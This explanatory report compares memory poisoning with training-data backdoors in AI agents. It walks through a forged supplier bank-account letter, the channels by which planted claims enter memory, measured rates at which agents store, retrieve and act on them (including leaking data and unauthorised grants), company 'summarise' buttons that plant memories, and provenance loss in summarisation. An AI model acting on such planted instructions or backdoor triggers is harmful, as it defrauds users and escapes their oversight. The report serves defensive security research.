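# Memory poisoning and training data poisoning: what each implies for trust in AI agents

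## Agents, memory and training: the background

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system whose central model makes plans, calls tools, acts on the outside world and adjusts to the results. The tools might be a web browser, a company's email or its payment system. People often let agents use these tools without watching each step, so an agent relying on false information can take a wrong action before anyone checks.

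An agent's information is stored in two places, and an attacker can corrupt either one. The model's weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. Persistent memory is text or records that the agent stores outside the weights and can read in later sessions. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store content that will mislead or misdirect it in a later session. Training data poisoning means placing content in a model's training data so that the trained weights produce a behaviour the attacker chose. The two can look much alike from the outside, since either may leave an agent that works well most of the time and occasionally serves the attacker. But they give quite different grounds for distrust because weights and memory are created in different ways.

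### How training sets the weights

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. They first collect and clean an immense quantity of text from across the internet. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples. The model tries to predict the next piece of text, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

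Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as examples of good assistant answers. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of sample answers. The model produces an output, receives a reward or penalty, and has its weights adjusted to favour outputs that score well. The scores may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check that the answer is right. Each of these stages takes in data, so bad data can enter at any of them.

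Developers build a usable product around the model only after this. In the same report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat interface, web access and filters added. An agent's tools, memory and system prompt are part of the system in this sense. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before everything else the model reads.

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of repeated updates, which lead most developers to deploy "frozen" models. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats another reason as more important. A released model's test results, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, so if an operator changes the weights, those documents describe a model that is no longer running.

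A model's fixed weights are also shared among its users. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a single set may serve millions of people with different histories and preferences, and that nothing in the weights distinguishes one user from another. Knowledge stored this way is hard to update selectively. A user can correct a factual error in conversation, and the model can use the correction while it remains in its context, but this doesn't change the weights.

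Most agents do not train while in use, but some systems do. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that updated itself in real time from its exchanges on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the United States standards institute. *In-Cell Learning* concerns language models that update their own weights while in use. In such a system, a stranger's message can become training data, which makes memory poisoning and training data poisoning harder to tell apart.

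### The memory loop

If the weights cannot change, whatever an agent learns on the job has to reach the model through its input. The context window limits the size of that input, which includes the system prompt, the user's request and the results of tool calls. The window empties when the session ends, so agents use persistent memory to keep what they have learned. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that has no memory and so, on Monday, retries the same fix that crashed the software on Friday.

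Du writes the working of an agent with memory as a pair of equations, here with the weights θ set apart at the end of the first:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ; θ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, such as a message or the result of a tool call. The function R retrieves the entries relevant to that input from the memory M. The model π takes the input, the retrieved entries and the current goals g, and produces an action a. The second line is the writing step, in which an update rule U computes the next state of the memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. Memory has a time index in these equations, but the weights do not. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing memory as affecting behaviour through what the agent retrieves while the weights stay fixed.

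Retrieval, the reading step, usually works by similarity. The system turns each entry and the current request into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together, and picks the entries nearest the request. Such a store is good at finding what resembles the request and poor at anything else; Du notes that it cannot answer questions about what caused what. Similarity also does not measure truth, so a false statement about a supplier's bank is just as close to a question about that bank as a true one.

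The writing step involves more judgement. Some systems follow fixed rules, such as summarising the conversation every so many turns, while others give the model a memory tool and let it decide when to use it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes why that decision is awkward for the company's model, Claude, which has to choose what to keep before it knows what will come next. Entries may also change after the agent first writes them. Du argues that in a well-designed system, the update rule also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. This later rewriting and merging is called consolidation. Anthropic's version, which it calls "dreaming", is meant to organise the memory and correct its mistakes.

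An agent's actions determine what it writes to memory, and what it has written shapes its later actions, so a single bad entry can, according to Du, pollute the store for many steps. Those steps may be far apart in time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that spend most of their time asleep. An event wakes the agent and starts a session, in which the agent does its work and saves information for the next run before going back to sleep. The event can be a scheduled task or a signal from another program, with no user present.

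### An invoice and two bank accounts

Suppose a small firm uses an assistant of this kind to pay its suppliers. In March the user tells it that a supplier's account is A, and the assistant stores that. In June a document attached to an email gives the supplier's account as B. The assistant reads the document during its normal work and may store that too. When an invoice falls due in July, the assistant retrieves one or both entries and has to decide which account to pay.

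B could be an attack, but suppliers do change banks, and they tend to announce it in this sort of email. The assistant sends the money to a thief if it acts on a forgery, but if it ignores a genuine notice, it may send the money to a closed account and leave the supplier unpaid. Reading the document more closely may not help, because a competent forger writes what a real supplier would write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, call attacks of this type "weak-signal", meaning that the text contains no suspicious command or odd phrasing for a filter to catch.

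In the second case, no forged letter has arrived and the memory holds only A, which is correct. Instead, the model's training data included text that an attacker had planted, which left a backdoor in the weights. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here, when an invoice contains a certain phrase, the assistant sends the payment to an account the attacker chose. On every other invoice, it pays the right account. The firm could read the assistant's entire memory and find nothing wrong. This case is imaginary, but researchers have trained backdoors into language models to study them.

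### Prompt injection, poisoned collections and poisoned memory

Security writers do not always distinguish memory poisoning from two related attacks. One is prompt injection, which NIST traces to the fact that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. When the sentence comes from a web page, email or file that the agent reads, rather than from the user, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. In the supplier case, the emailed document would contain a line telling the assistant to pay B at once, and the assistant would do so. The danger lasts about as long as the text stays in the context window. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says that the effect typically disappears when the conversation ends, while a planted memory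 may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Dash and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by effort, since an injected instruction has to be in the context every time it is to work, while a poisoned memory needs one successful write.

Memory poisoning also resembles the poisoning of a document collection. Many agents search shared files, such as a company's contracts or internal wiki, and place what they find in the model's input. An attacker might add a file called "approved supplier accounts" to the folder. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers this technique and adds that the attacker can word the content so that common queries will retrieve it. Planted files and memories both persist after a session ends, but they differ in authorship. The agent writes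 its own memory entries, often in its own words, and they come back to it as existing knowledge. A planted file still has a name, a location and perhaps an owner, and everyone who searches the folder can come across it.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap at the start of an attack. MITRE's *Memory* entry defines memory poisoning as manipulation that persists into future chat sessions, and names direct and indirect prompt injection as the ways to plant it. The emailed document may therefore well be a prompt injection when it arrives. It becomes memory poisoning when the assistant stores "the supplier's account is B", after which the email is no longer involved. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes the result as poisoned state: the attack need not hijack any tool at first except the one that writes to memory, but it can later influence how the agent handles files, code and tools.

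Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry's claim came from and through which channel it arrived. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the security organisation's work on memory poisoning similarly complains that developers regard memory files as a convenience, when in practice the files are part of the environment the agent trusts.

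### Two senses of trust

The word "trust" covers two relations here that are often confused. The first is trust in the agent, or how far other people and systems may rely on what it does. The firm's owner trusts the assistant in this sense by letting it pay invoices unchecked, and so does another company's agent when it acts on the assistant's messages. NIST refers to this relation when it warns that attackers can exploit the trust users place in AI systems. The second is trust in a stored claim, or how far the agent itself may rely on an entry in its memory. Dash and colleagues refer to this relation when they write that agents treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge.

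An agent's memory and its weights can fail independently. An assistant with sound weights may hold a false entry about one supplier, and once someone has found the entry, the firm has little reason to stop using the assistant for its other correspondence. An assistant with a backdoor in its weights may have a perfectly accurate memory, but that doesn't protect anyone from the backdoor. The two are still connected, because the model's weights determine which records it treats as true. An assistant that makes payments based on its records therefore deserves no more trust than its handling of those records does.

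Both kinds of trust also come in degrees and depend on the task. An entry might be good enough for drafting a payment but not for sending one.

### Who the attackers are

Security researchers set out their assumptions in a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they want, what they can access and what the system relies on being true. Shahriar and colleagues note that a threat model for agents must include adversary capabilities unrelated to model access, such as writing to an agent's memory or publishing content that the agent will retrieve.

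In the emailed-document case, the attacker is an outsider who can only put text where the agent will read it. Dash and colleagues assume that this person cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the model's reasoning, and does not know which model the agent runs on. *MemPoison* (2026) also lets the attacker send messages as a user or through another agent, but still without access to the weights or the memory database. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the claim in the form the attacker wants and retrieves it later, when a payment is due. For the invoice fraud, the attacker needs only a supplier's name, a plausible letter and an email address that the assistant reads. Dash and colleagues leave out more powerful attackers, such as an employee who can edit the database directly, as a separate problem from the weaknesses they study.

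An attacker who poisons training data must act much earlier than one who poisons an agent's memory, and needs control over some of the data the developer trains on. NIST lists several ways to do this. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning and human feedback may draw on contributions from many people, any of whom could be hostile. An attacker can also publish a model that contains a backdoor, for others to build on. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it requires control of the model itself. NIST considers poisoning attacks in general hard to carry out in practice because they require some control over training, but it adds that for generative models, controlling a relatively small portion of the dataset may be enough.

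To steal from the firm this way, the attacker has to plant text long before the payment, probably without knowing which companies will use the model or whether any of them will give it access to their bank accounts. Someone then has to send an invoice containing the trigger phrase to the same inbox that the forger reached with one letter. However, the backdoor is present in every agent that runs on those weights, while the forger has corrupted only one assistant's records.

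## How a false claim enters an agent's memory and resurfaces

The forger's part in the invoice fraud ends when the email arrives in June. The firm loses money only if the assistant then writes the claim about account B to its memory, retrieves that entry when the invoice falls due in July, and uses it by paying B. If any of these steps fails, the money goes to account A as usual.

Researchers usually measure these stages separately and then combine them. The probability that an attack works from end to end is

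P(written, retrieved and used) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The formula doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because each factor after the first counts only the cases that survived the stage before. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor. An agent that almost never writes planted claims is fairly safe from this attack, however readily it would act on one.

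Published "attack success rates" are easy to misread because the term is used for different stages of an attack. Dash and colleagues count only whether the planted claim reached the agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent obeys a planted instruction in the session where it first reads it, before memory is involved.

### Four channels into memory

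According to Dash and colleagues, agents write to long-term memory through four channels, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

The simplest way for a false claim to enter an agent's memory is through an explicit instruction. The agent reads text telling it to store something and stores it as given. Users can use this to save facts, but a prompt injection in an emailed document can also use it to save a false claim.

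Many agents also have a standing policy in their system prompt, such as an instruction to save anything that seems important. A false claim can then enter memory without anyone giving a command to save it. The forged letter states that the supplier has changed banks, and the assistant saves this as important.

A false claim can also enter memory through compaction. When the context window fills up or the session ends, the agent saves a summary of what has happened. The assistant read the letter that day, so the summary may include account B, often without naming its source.

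Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. If the assistant pays B once and the bank accepts the transfer, the assistant may save its steps as the way to pay this supplier. Dash and colleagues consider procedures a more serious target than stored facts because they directly control what the agent does next time. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated, so an attacker's step becomes better established each time the agent performs it.

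The first attacks on agent memory assumed a more powerful attacker than someone who can only send forged emails. In AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker could place entries directly in the agent's memory or knowledge base. A year later, Dong and colleagues removed that requirement with MINJA, in which the attacker talks to the agent as a user would and leads it to save a harmful plan of action itself. Both attacks established that a corrupted memory can steer an agent. But Torres, Shrestha and Misra argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) that an outsider would need access to the database or the user's account to carry them out.

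Torres and colleagues therefore limited their attacker to sending an email or a calendar invitation. They adapted five existing memory systems to work as office assistants, ran each with four language models, and let each build up a memory over a simulated working week. In their main example, which resembles the invoice fraud, an email reports that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, each run five times, the assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time. The activation rate, measured after retrieval, averaged about 60%.

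ExpeL had the lowest activation rates of the five systems, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It treats its records of earlier tasks as examples to learn from, whereas the other systems mostly treat their entries as facts. The way an agent uses its records can therefore affect the outcome even after it has stored a false one.

Torres and colleagues tested an ordinary prompt injection from an existing benchmark. The assistants stored it about as often as the purpose-made attacks, but it did much worse at the later stages. It was not written with later requests in mind, and the assistants seldom retrieved it. Its activation rate in later sessions never exceeded 16.7%.

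### From the document to the later session

*Hidden in Memory* tested all three stages on six commercial and open models that were current in May 2026. The researchers assembled 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory that the attacker wants the assistant to store. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, court filings, patents and computer code. In 500 of the pairs, the false memory was about things such as the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, and was meant to influence later conversations. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools. The attacker used one general method for all the pairs and could neither see the memory nor take part in the later session.

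Each model read the documents and answered an innocent question about them. A separate language model judged whether anything in the memory matched the attacker's claim. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the planted claim in 99.8% of the conversational cases and 91.5% of the tool-use cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. When it declined, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction.

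For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the claims and opened a new session without the document. They tested every model with the same number of planted entries, including models that rarely wrote such claims. Half of the new requests concerned the same subject as the planted claim, and half were unrelated. A separate model chose which memories were relevant. In the conversational tests, it retrieved the planted entry for 90–95% of the related requests and 3–8% of the unrelated ones. In the tool-use tests, the figures were 94–98% and 13–18%.

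Agents were also more likely to act on the planted entry when the request was related to it. With the entry in their context, they acted on it in 60–89% of related tool-use tasks, depending on the model, and in 6–17% of unrelated ones. The researchers' explanation is that a planted entry works best when it resembles helpful background, such as a preference or an office procedure, because the agent can then follow it and still appear to be doing what the user asked. In simulated corporate finance jobs, agents followed the planted entry in 32 of 54 runs, counting related and unrelated requests together.

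Some claims were hard to plant but effective once in place. Entries meant to make an agent leak private data were among the least likely to get into memory. Yet every model acted on at least 44% of those that were there, and across all models they worked more often than any other type of tool-use claim. The researchers suggest that agents have trouble distinguishing a leak from ordinary work with files and messages. Similarly, in the conversational tests, models that controlled their own memory saved invented facts about the user less often than other kinds of claim. But when such a fact was already in memory, they tended to treat it as a firm requirement, for example by reshaping their advice around a health condition the user did not have.

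The results for GPT-5.4 on tool-use claims can serve as a worked example. There were 100 claims followed by a related request. The model wrote 81 of them to memory, the memory manager retrieved 73 of those 81 (90.1%), and the agent acted on 63 of the 73 (86.3%). The end-to-end rate is

0.81 × 0.901 × 0.863 ≈ 0.63

For another 100 claims, the later request was unrelated. The model wrote 79 of these, almost as many as before, but the manager retrieved only 11 and the agent acted on 3. The end-to-end rate falls to

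0.79 × 0.139 × 0.273 ≈ 0.03

| Model and later request | Claims | Written | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, related request | 100 | 81 | 73 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4, unrelated request | 100 | 79 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, related request | 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ended at 3 in 100, even with related requests, but it got there by writing only three of the claims to memory and then acting on all three. Three cases are too few to show how it usually behaves, and in the larger test it acted on 60% of the planted entries when the request was related. At either rate, most of its protection came from rarely writing the claims to memory, so an attacker who found another way to get a claim in would meet much less resistance.

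The researchers computed end-to-end success rates for five of the models. When the later request was related to the false entry, 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversational attacks succeeded, as did 3.0% to 66.0% of the tool-use attacks. When the request was unrelated, the success rate never rose above 5%. That low rate does little to protect the firm, because a false bank account matters only when someone asks the assistant to pay that supplier, and that request is always related to the entry.

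### The software around the model

These rates depend on both the model and the software around it, which determines how a document appears in the model's input, how the memory tool works, and where the user's words end and outside material begins. *Hidden in Memory* tested models in set-ups imitating other companies' products. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted claim to memory in the GPT-style set-up, but fewer in the Claude-style and Gemini-style ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained comparatively resistant to tool-use claims even in more permissive set-ups, and the paper suggests that the model's safety training may explain this resistance.

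The write rate also depends on which component saves memories. In some products, a separate memory manager watches the conversation and decides what to keep. With this arrangement, GPT-5.5's write rate fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for conversational claims and from 91.5% to 46.5% for tool-use claims. The attack now succeeds only if the assistant includes the planted claim in its answer and the manager then decides to save it. Changing only the manager's model altered the overall write rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

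Retrieval also depends on design choices. Some products place every stored memory in the context, which makes P(retrieved | written) equal to 1. Others search by similarity and fetch a fixed number of entries. When the researchers fetched the 15 closest entries from a store of 40 to 60, the planted conversational claims came back for 34–44% of unrelated requests. Fetching only five reduced this to 3–6%. The change barely affected tool-use claims, which came back for at least 98% of unrelated requests because they resembled what people generally ask agents to do.

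Dash and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. One class of attack consists of plausible false statements with no command in them, like the forged letter. OpenClaw wrote 8.33% of these to memory, and 5.93% of the written ones influenced a later session. For HERMES, the figures were 64.50% and 42.12%. Multiplying the two rates for each agent shows that about 0.5% of all the false statements influenced a later session in OpenClaw, compared with about 27% in HERMES.

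HERMES has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save and reaches its compaction limit sooner. It also puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Designers choose features like these because they help an agent with long tasks. Dash and colleagues conclude that the more freely an agent writes and retrieves memories, the easier it is to poison. However, they tested only two agents and one model, which is a small basis for a general rule. In the email and web tests, they also gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting it fetch the text itself, so rates in a real inbox could be quite different.

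Their results also show that a high write rate can overstate how effective an attack is. On OpenClaw, one class of attack that contained commands reached memory in 67.89% of cases, and another did so in 18.25%. But entries from the second class were over three times as likely to influence a later session, so the end-to-end success rates were about 9% and 8%.

### Entries that persist and entries that propagate

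All these experiments follow a planted entry into a single later session. An assistant in real use keeps working after that, and each new task can change its memory again. Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark to follow a planted instruction across many sessions. It contains 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 task sessions in which an agent handles office work, travel, banking or Slack messages. In 31 of them, the agent moves between all four kinds of work. In another 31, it does the same after its memory has filled with earlier conversations.

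The attacker can add text to the result of only one tool call. The agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues ran these task sequences with five memory systems (A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora), which store information in different forms, such as linked notes, extracted facts or a graph of entities and their relations.

The researchers distinguish persistence from propagation. A planted instruction persists when the agent retrieves an entry created by the original write. It propagates when a later write puts it in a new entry or adds it to a previously harmless one. In the invoice case, the June note about account B persists if the assistant reads it again in July. If the assistant then pays B and records the payment, it creates a second entry naming B. In September it might retrieve only the payment record, which looks like independent evidence that B is the right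 account.

With the model GPT-5.6 Luna and a basic attack, copies surfaced without the originals in at most 8% of the sessions that retrieved any poison, but the two often appeared together. In A-MEM, copies were present in 40% of the poisoned retrievals, and in 63% when the researchers adapted the attack to the memory system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement. An agent would be wrong to count these entries as separate confirmations, because they all come from the same tool result.

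Four of the five systems stored some form of the basic instruction in more than 97% of runs. Mem0 stored it in 61%, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and loses some of the other content. Torres and colleagues also found that Mem0 sometimes failed to preserve an attack, for much the same reason.

Retrieval rates varied more widely, from 33% of later tasks with Graphiti to 90% with A-MEM. Graphiti keeps the text of each session but returns only short facts drawn from it. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the stored text contained the instruction word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned omitted it.

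An agent that always retrieved the adapted instruction didn't always carry it out. When Yang and colleagues combined Letta with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the instruction was in the agent's context for every later task, but the agent carried it out in about 15% of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Letta retrieved the instruction for only 72% of later tasks, yet the agent carried it out in 46% of all later tasks. Someone who compared only what the two agents retrieved would therefore misjudge which was more dangerous.

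In the trajectories that mixed all four kinds of work, the attack's effect declined over later sessions in four of the systems. The exception was Letta, where the agent still carried out the instruction in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. Letta keeps a core block of memory that the agent sees in every session, so an instruction that gets into this block doesn't have to compete with other entries.

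But Letta did best of all when the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. Its retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack never affected a later task. A test on an empty memory can therefore be a poor guide to how the same system will behave after months of use.

A crowded memory only partly protected the other four systems. With Memora, the agent carried out the planted instruction in 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs. The second figure matters more to the firm, since a single transfer to the wrong account is enough to lose the money. The agents still completed most of their legitimate tasks, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

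### Planted memories outside the laboratory

*Hidden in Memory* also reports manual tests of its attacks on the ordinary web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, each stored the planted claim in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the problem exists in the products as well as in the researchers' imitations of them. The researchers used attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the figures don't show how often a new attack would work.

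Microsoft (2026) found that businesses were already trying to plant memories in their visitors' assistants. Over 60 days, its Defender researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included finance, health and legal services. The links typically sat behind a button that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. In the most aggressive examples, companies tried to store whole passages of advertising copy.

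All of the prompts came from real companies rather than hackers or scammers, and one of the companies sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a ready-made package for adding such buttons to a website. Microsoft compares the technique to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that keeps showing people unwanted ads.

These buttons have an advantage over the forged letter because clicking one puts the request in the box where the user normally types. The request enters through the explicit-instruction channel and appears to come from the user, the one person entitled to use that channel, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own wish. A rule against obeying instructions found in documents might not stop it.

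Microsoft also warns that the trust may spread further than the company intended. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to treat the whole site as authoritative may give extra weight to a stranger's comment, which could contain a more harmful instruction.

Other reports come from outside the laboratory. Dash and colleagues cite 2025 accounts by security researchers of memory poisoning in Google's Gemini and in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. As a further sign of the danger, Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket about a cryptocurrency-stealing campaign that spread through 34 software packages, but they do not explain what part agent memory played in it.

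Much less is known about actual harm. Microsoft's count of attempts does not show how many assistants saved the entry or how many later recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its examples of serious damage are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of an instruction hidden behind a summary button weeks earlier. The findings show that companies have the motive and the tools to plant memories, but not that anyone has lost money as a result.

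This harm would also be hard to notice. A biased recommendation looks much like an unbiased one, and the person who receives it has probably forgotten the button. The supplier would at least complain about a missing payment, but the firm would then have to connect a July transfer to a June email, which would be much harder if the assistant's memory no longer recorded where account B came from.

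## How summarising strips a stored claim of its source

When the forged letter arrives, the assistant's input includes several reasons to be cautious about account B. The text is in an email tool's result, so it did not come from the user. The letter bears the supplier's name, but anyone can type that. It may even include a hedge, such as "our account should be B from July, once our bank confirms". By the time the invoice is due, the assistant's memory may contain only "The supplier's account is B".

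An agent's routine summarising can strip a stored claim of its source without anyone tampering with the memory. A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and which channel it arrived through. Content is laundered when it loses its untrusted label because an agent rewrites it or receives it through a trusted intermediary, such as a reliable tool that passes on outside data.

### From "an email said" to "the account is B"

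The hedge can disappear as soon as a model turns the session into memory entries. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces seven sets of instructions for this step, five adapted from existing memory products. All seven specify concise declarative sentences that preserve exact values. The set based on Graphiti also forbids adding "confidence commentary" to a fact. A model that follows such instructions will keep the account number and may well drop "once our bank confirms".

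Summarising also removes the speaker when it turns "a letter from the supplier gives its account as B" into "the supplier's account is B". The channel through which the letter arrived is even easier to lose. During the session, a marker around the letter identifies it as a tool result, but the marker isn't part of any sentence, so it survives only if the software copies it into a separate field of the memory entry.

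Later merging can destroy that field too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug of this kind in a memory system that IBM uses in its products. An early version rebuilt the details of each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance that wasn't on the list. The team now uses an automated test to ensure that merging preserves provenance. Merging can also mix sources within one sentence. If the user once mentioned that the supplier is paid monthly, the memory may end up with "The supplier is paid monthly into account B", where "monthly" came from the user and "account B" from the forger.

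When the assistant retrieves this entry in July, no amount of careful reading will recover the source. Let C be the process that writes memories, H₁ a history in which the user gave the account as B, and H₂ one in which only the letter did. If

C(H₁) = C(H₂) = m

then an agent that sees only m has no basis for paying in the first case and refusing in the second.

### How often the source disappears

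Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations to test this. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or gives an instruction. In the other, the same content appears only in a tool result or an assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopts it. For example, a lookup of an airline's cancellation policy also returns a claim, attributed to a third-party report, that the user's home city is Asterhaven. A laundered memory would record only "The user's home city is Asterhaven".

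The researchers tested seven models with each of the seven sets of instructions. In 48 of 49 combinations, the model stored at least some of the unendorsed claims as plain facts, according to a separate model that judged the memories. The remaining combination stored none of these claims at all. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unendorsed claims, stored 17.8% without the necessary qualification and stored 8.2% with it. About two thirds of the claims that reached memory had lost their source.

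The models thus avoided most errors by omitting the claim, which offers little protection when an attacker has written it to be remembered. When the researchers marked the claim as one the model had to store, the share laundered rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who made each claim and how certain they were reduced this share to 9.9%, and the models kept just as many claims.

In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave the models a finished memory and a request that depended on it. The models were supposed to act if the user had supplied the fact in the memory and hold back otherwise.

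| Memory given to the model | Acted when it should not | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim alone, with a correct trust label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in words and a correct trust label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Claim alone, always with the lowest trust label | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The first row supports the argument about C. Without the source, the models acted about equally often whether or not they had permission. Mentioning the source in the sentence helped only a little. A separate label worked much better, probably in part because the prompt also explained what each label allowed.

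Those labels were correct by design, so the researchers also tested a complete system that had to work out the labels itself. A model read the original conversation and picked the message each memory came from, and software then assigned the label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while successful legitimate tasks went from 139 to 140. The test covered only one combination of models, and the labels had to be assigned while the conversation was still available.

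### Confident wording and claimed sources

Zhan and colleagues varied where a claim came from, while Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, varied how it was worded. In the test, an agent controls access to documents, and its memory wrongly describes a user called Alice as an administrator. When the memory contained the flat statement "Alice's clearance is admin", each of the five models wrongly granted 81% of requests, the highest rate possible given the mix of requests. Attributing the claim to a user substantially changed the result for only one model, and attributing it to a forged "system of record" made no difference.

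Hedges had more effect. With the wording "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models granted no improper requests, and the other three models granted between 24% and 40% of them. However, "reportedly" worked like a flat assertion on four of the five models. This weakness may fade as models improve, since the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across several kinds of hearsay wording.

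Kwon also fed five remarks about Alice to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and both stored all five as unattributed facts. This is better evidence that the products drop the speaker than that they remove hedges, as Kwon presents it, because the remarks were already fairly direct, for example "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". A test of a third product, Zep, used claims with real hedges. Zep stored none of the 12 claims containing "probably" as unhedged facts, but did so for 11 of the 12 introduced by "rumor has it".

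When Kwon told the extracting model to keep hedges, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. Keeping hedges would help with the supplier's genuine but tentative notice, but not against a forger who writes "our account is B" without a hedge.

Laundering also happens without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested agents that keep a record of who may do what. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then later limits this to lunches. A purchasing database then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The database entry grants no permission, but the model adds refreshments to its record of the buyer's permissions, and a second model places the order.

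Much of the problem came from summarising earlier summaries. Agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when a model wrote structured records from the full history in one pass, but 27.7% when the model updated the previous memory after each batch of messages.

### A defence that keeps the source outside the text

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had agents summarise outside content into memory during one task, then gave them a later task in which that memory could lead to a risky action. In their example, a web page recommends resuming "workflow PM-A011" in future, and the agent stores this as the user's own workflow.

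Six small open models wrote the memories, under instructions that didn't ask them to track sources. They presented outside content as the user's history or wishes in 86.7% to 100% of malicious cases. The resulting harm varied far more. On office and banking tasks, one 3-billion-parameter model misattributed content this way in 99.0% of the memories, but only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when most of the stored claims have lost their source.

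The defence, called PPMF, stores the source and trust level in fields that the software fills in according to the channel. The model that writes the memory cannot change them, so a letter that contains the words "confirmed by the user" gains nothing. When the agent proposes a payment, the software looks for the memories that supplied the account number. For each claim q, it applies the rule

trust(q) ≤ min {trust(o) : o is a source supporting q}

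and a payment requires a claim the user has confirmed. The rule applies to each claim separately, so in "The supplier is paid monthly into account B" the letter limits trust in the account number but not in the payment schedule.

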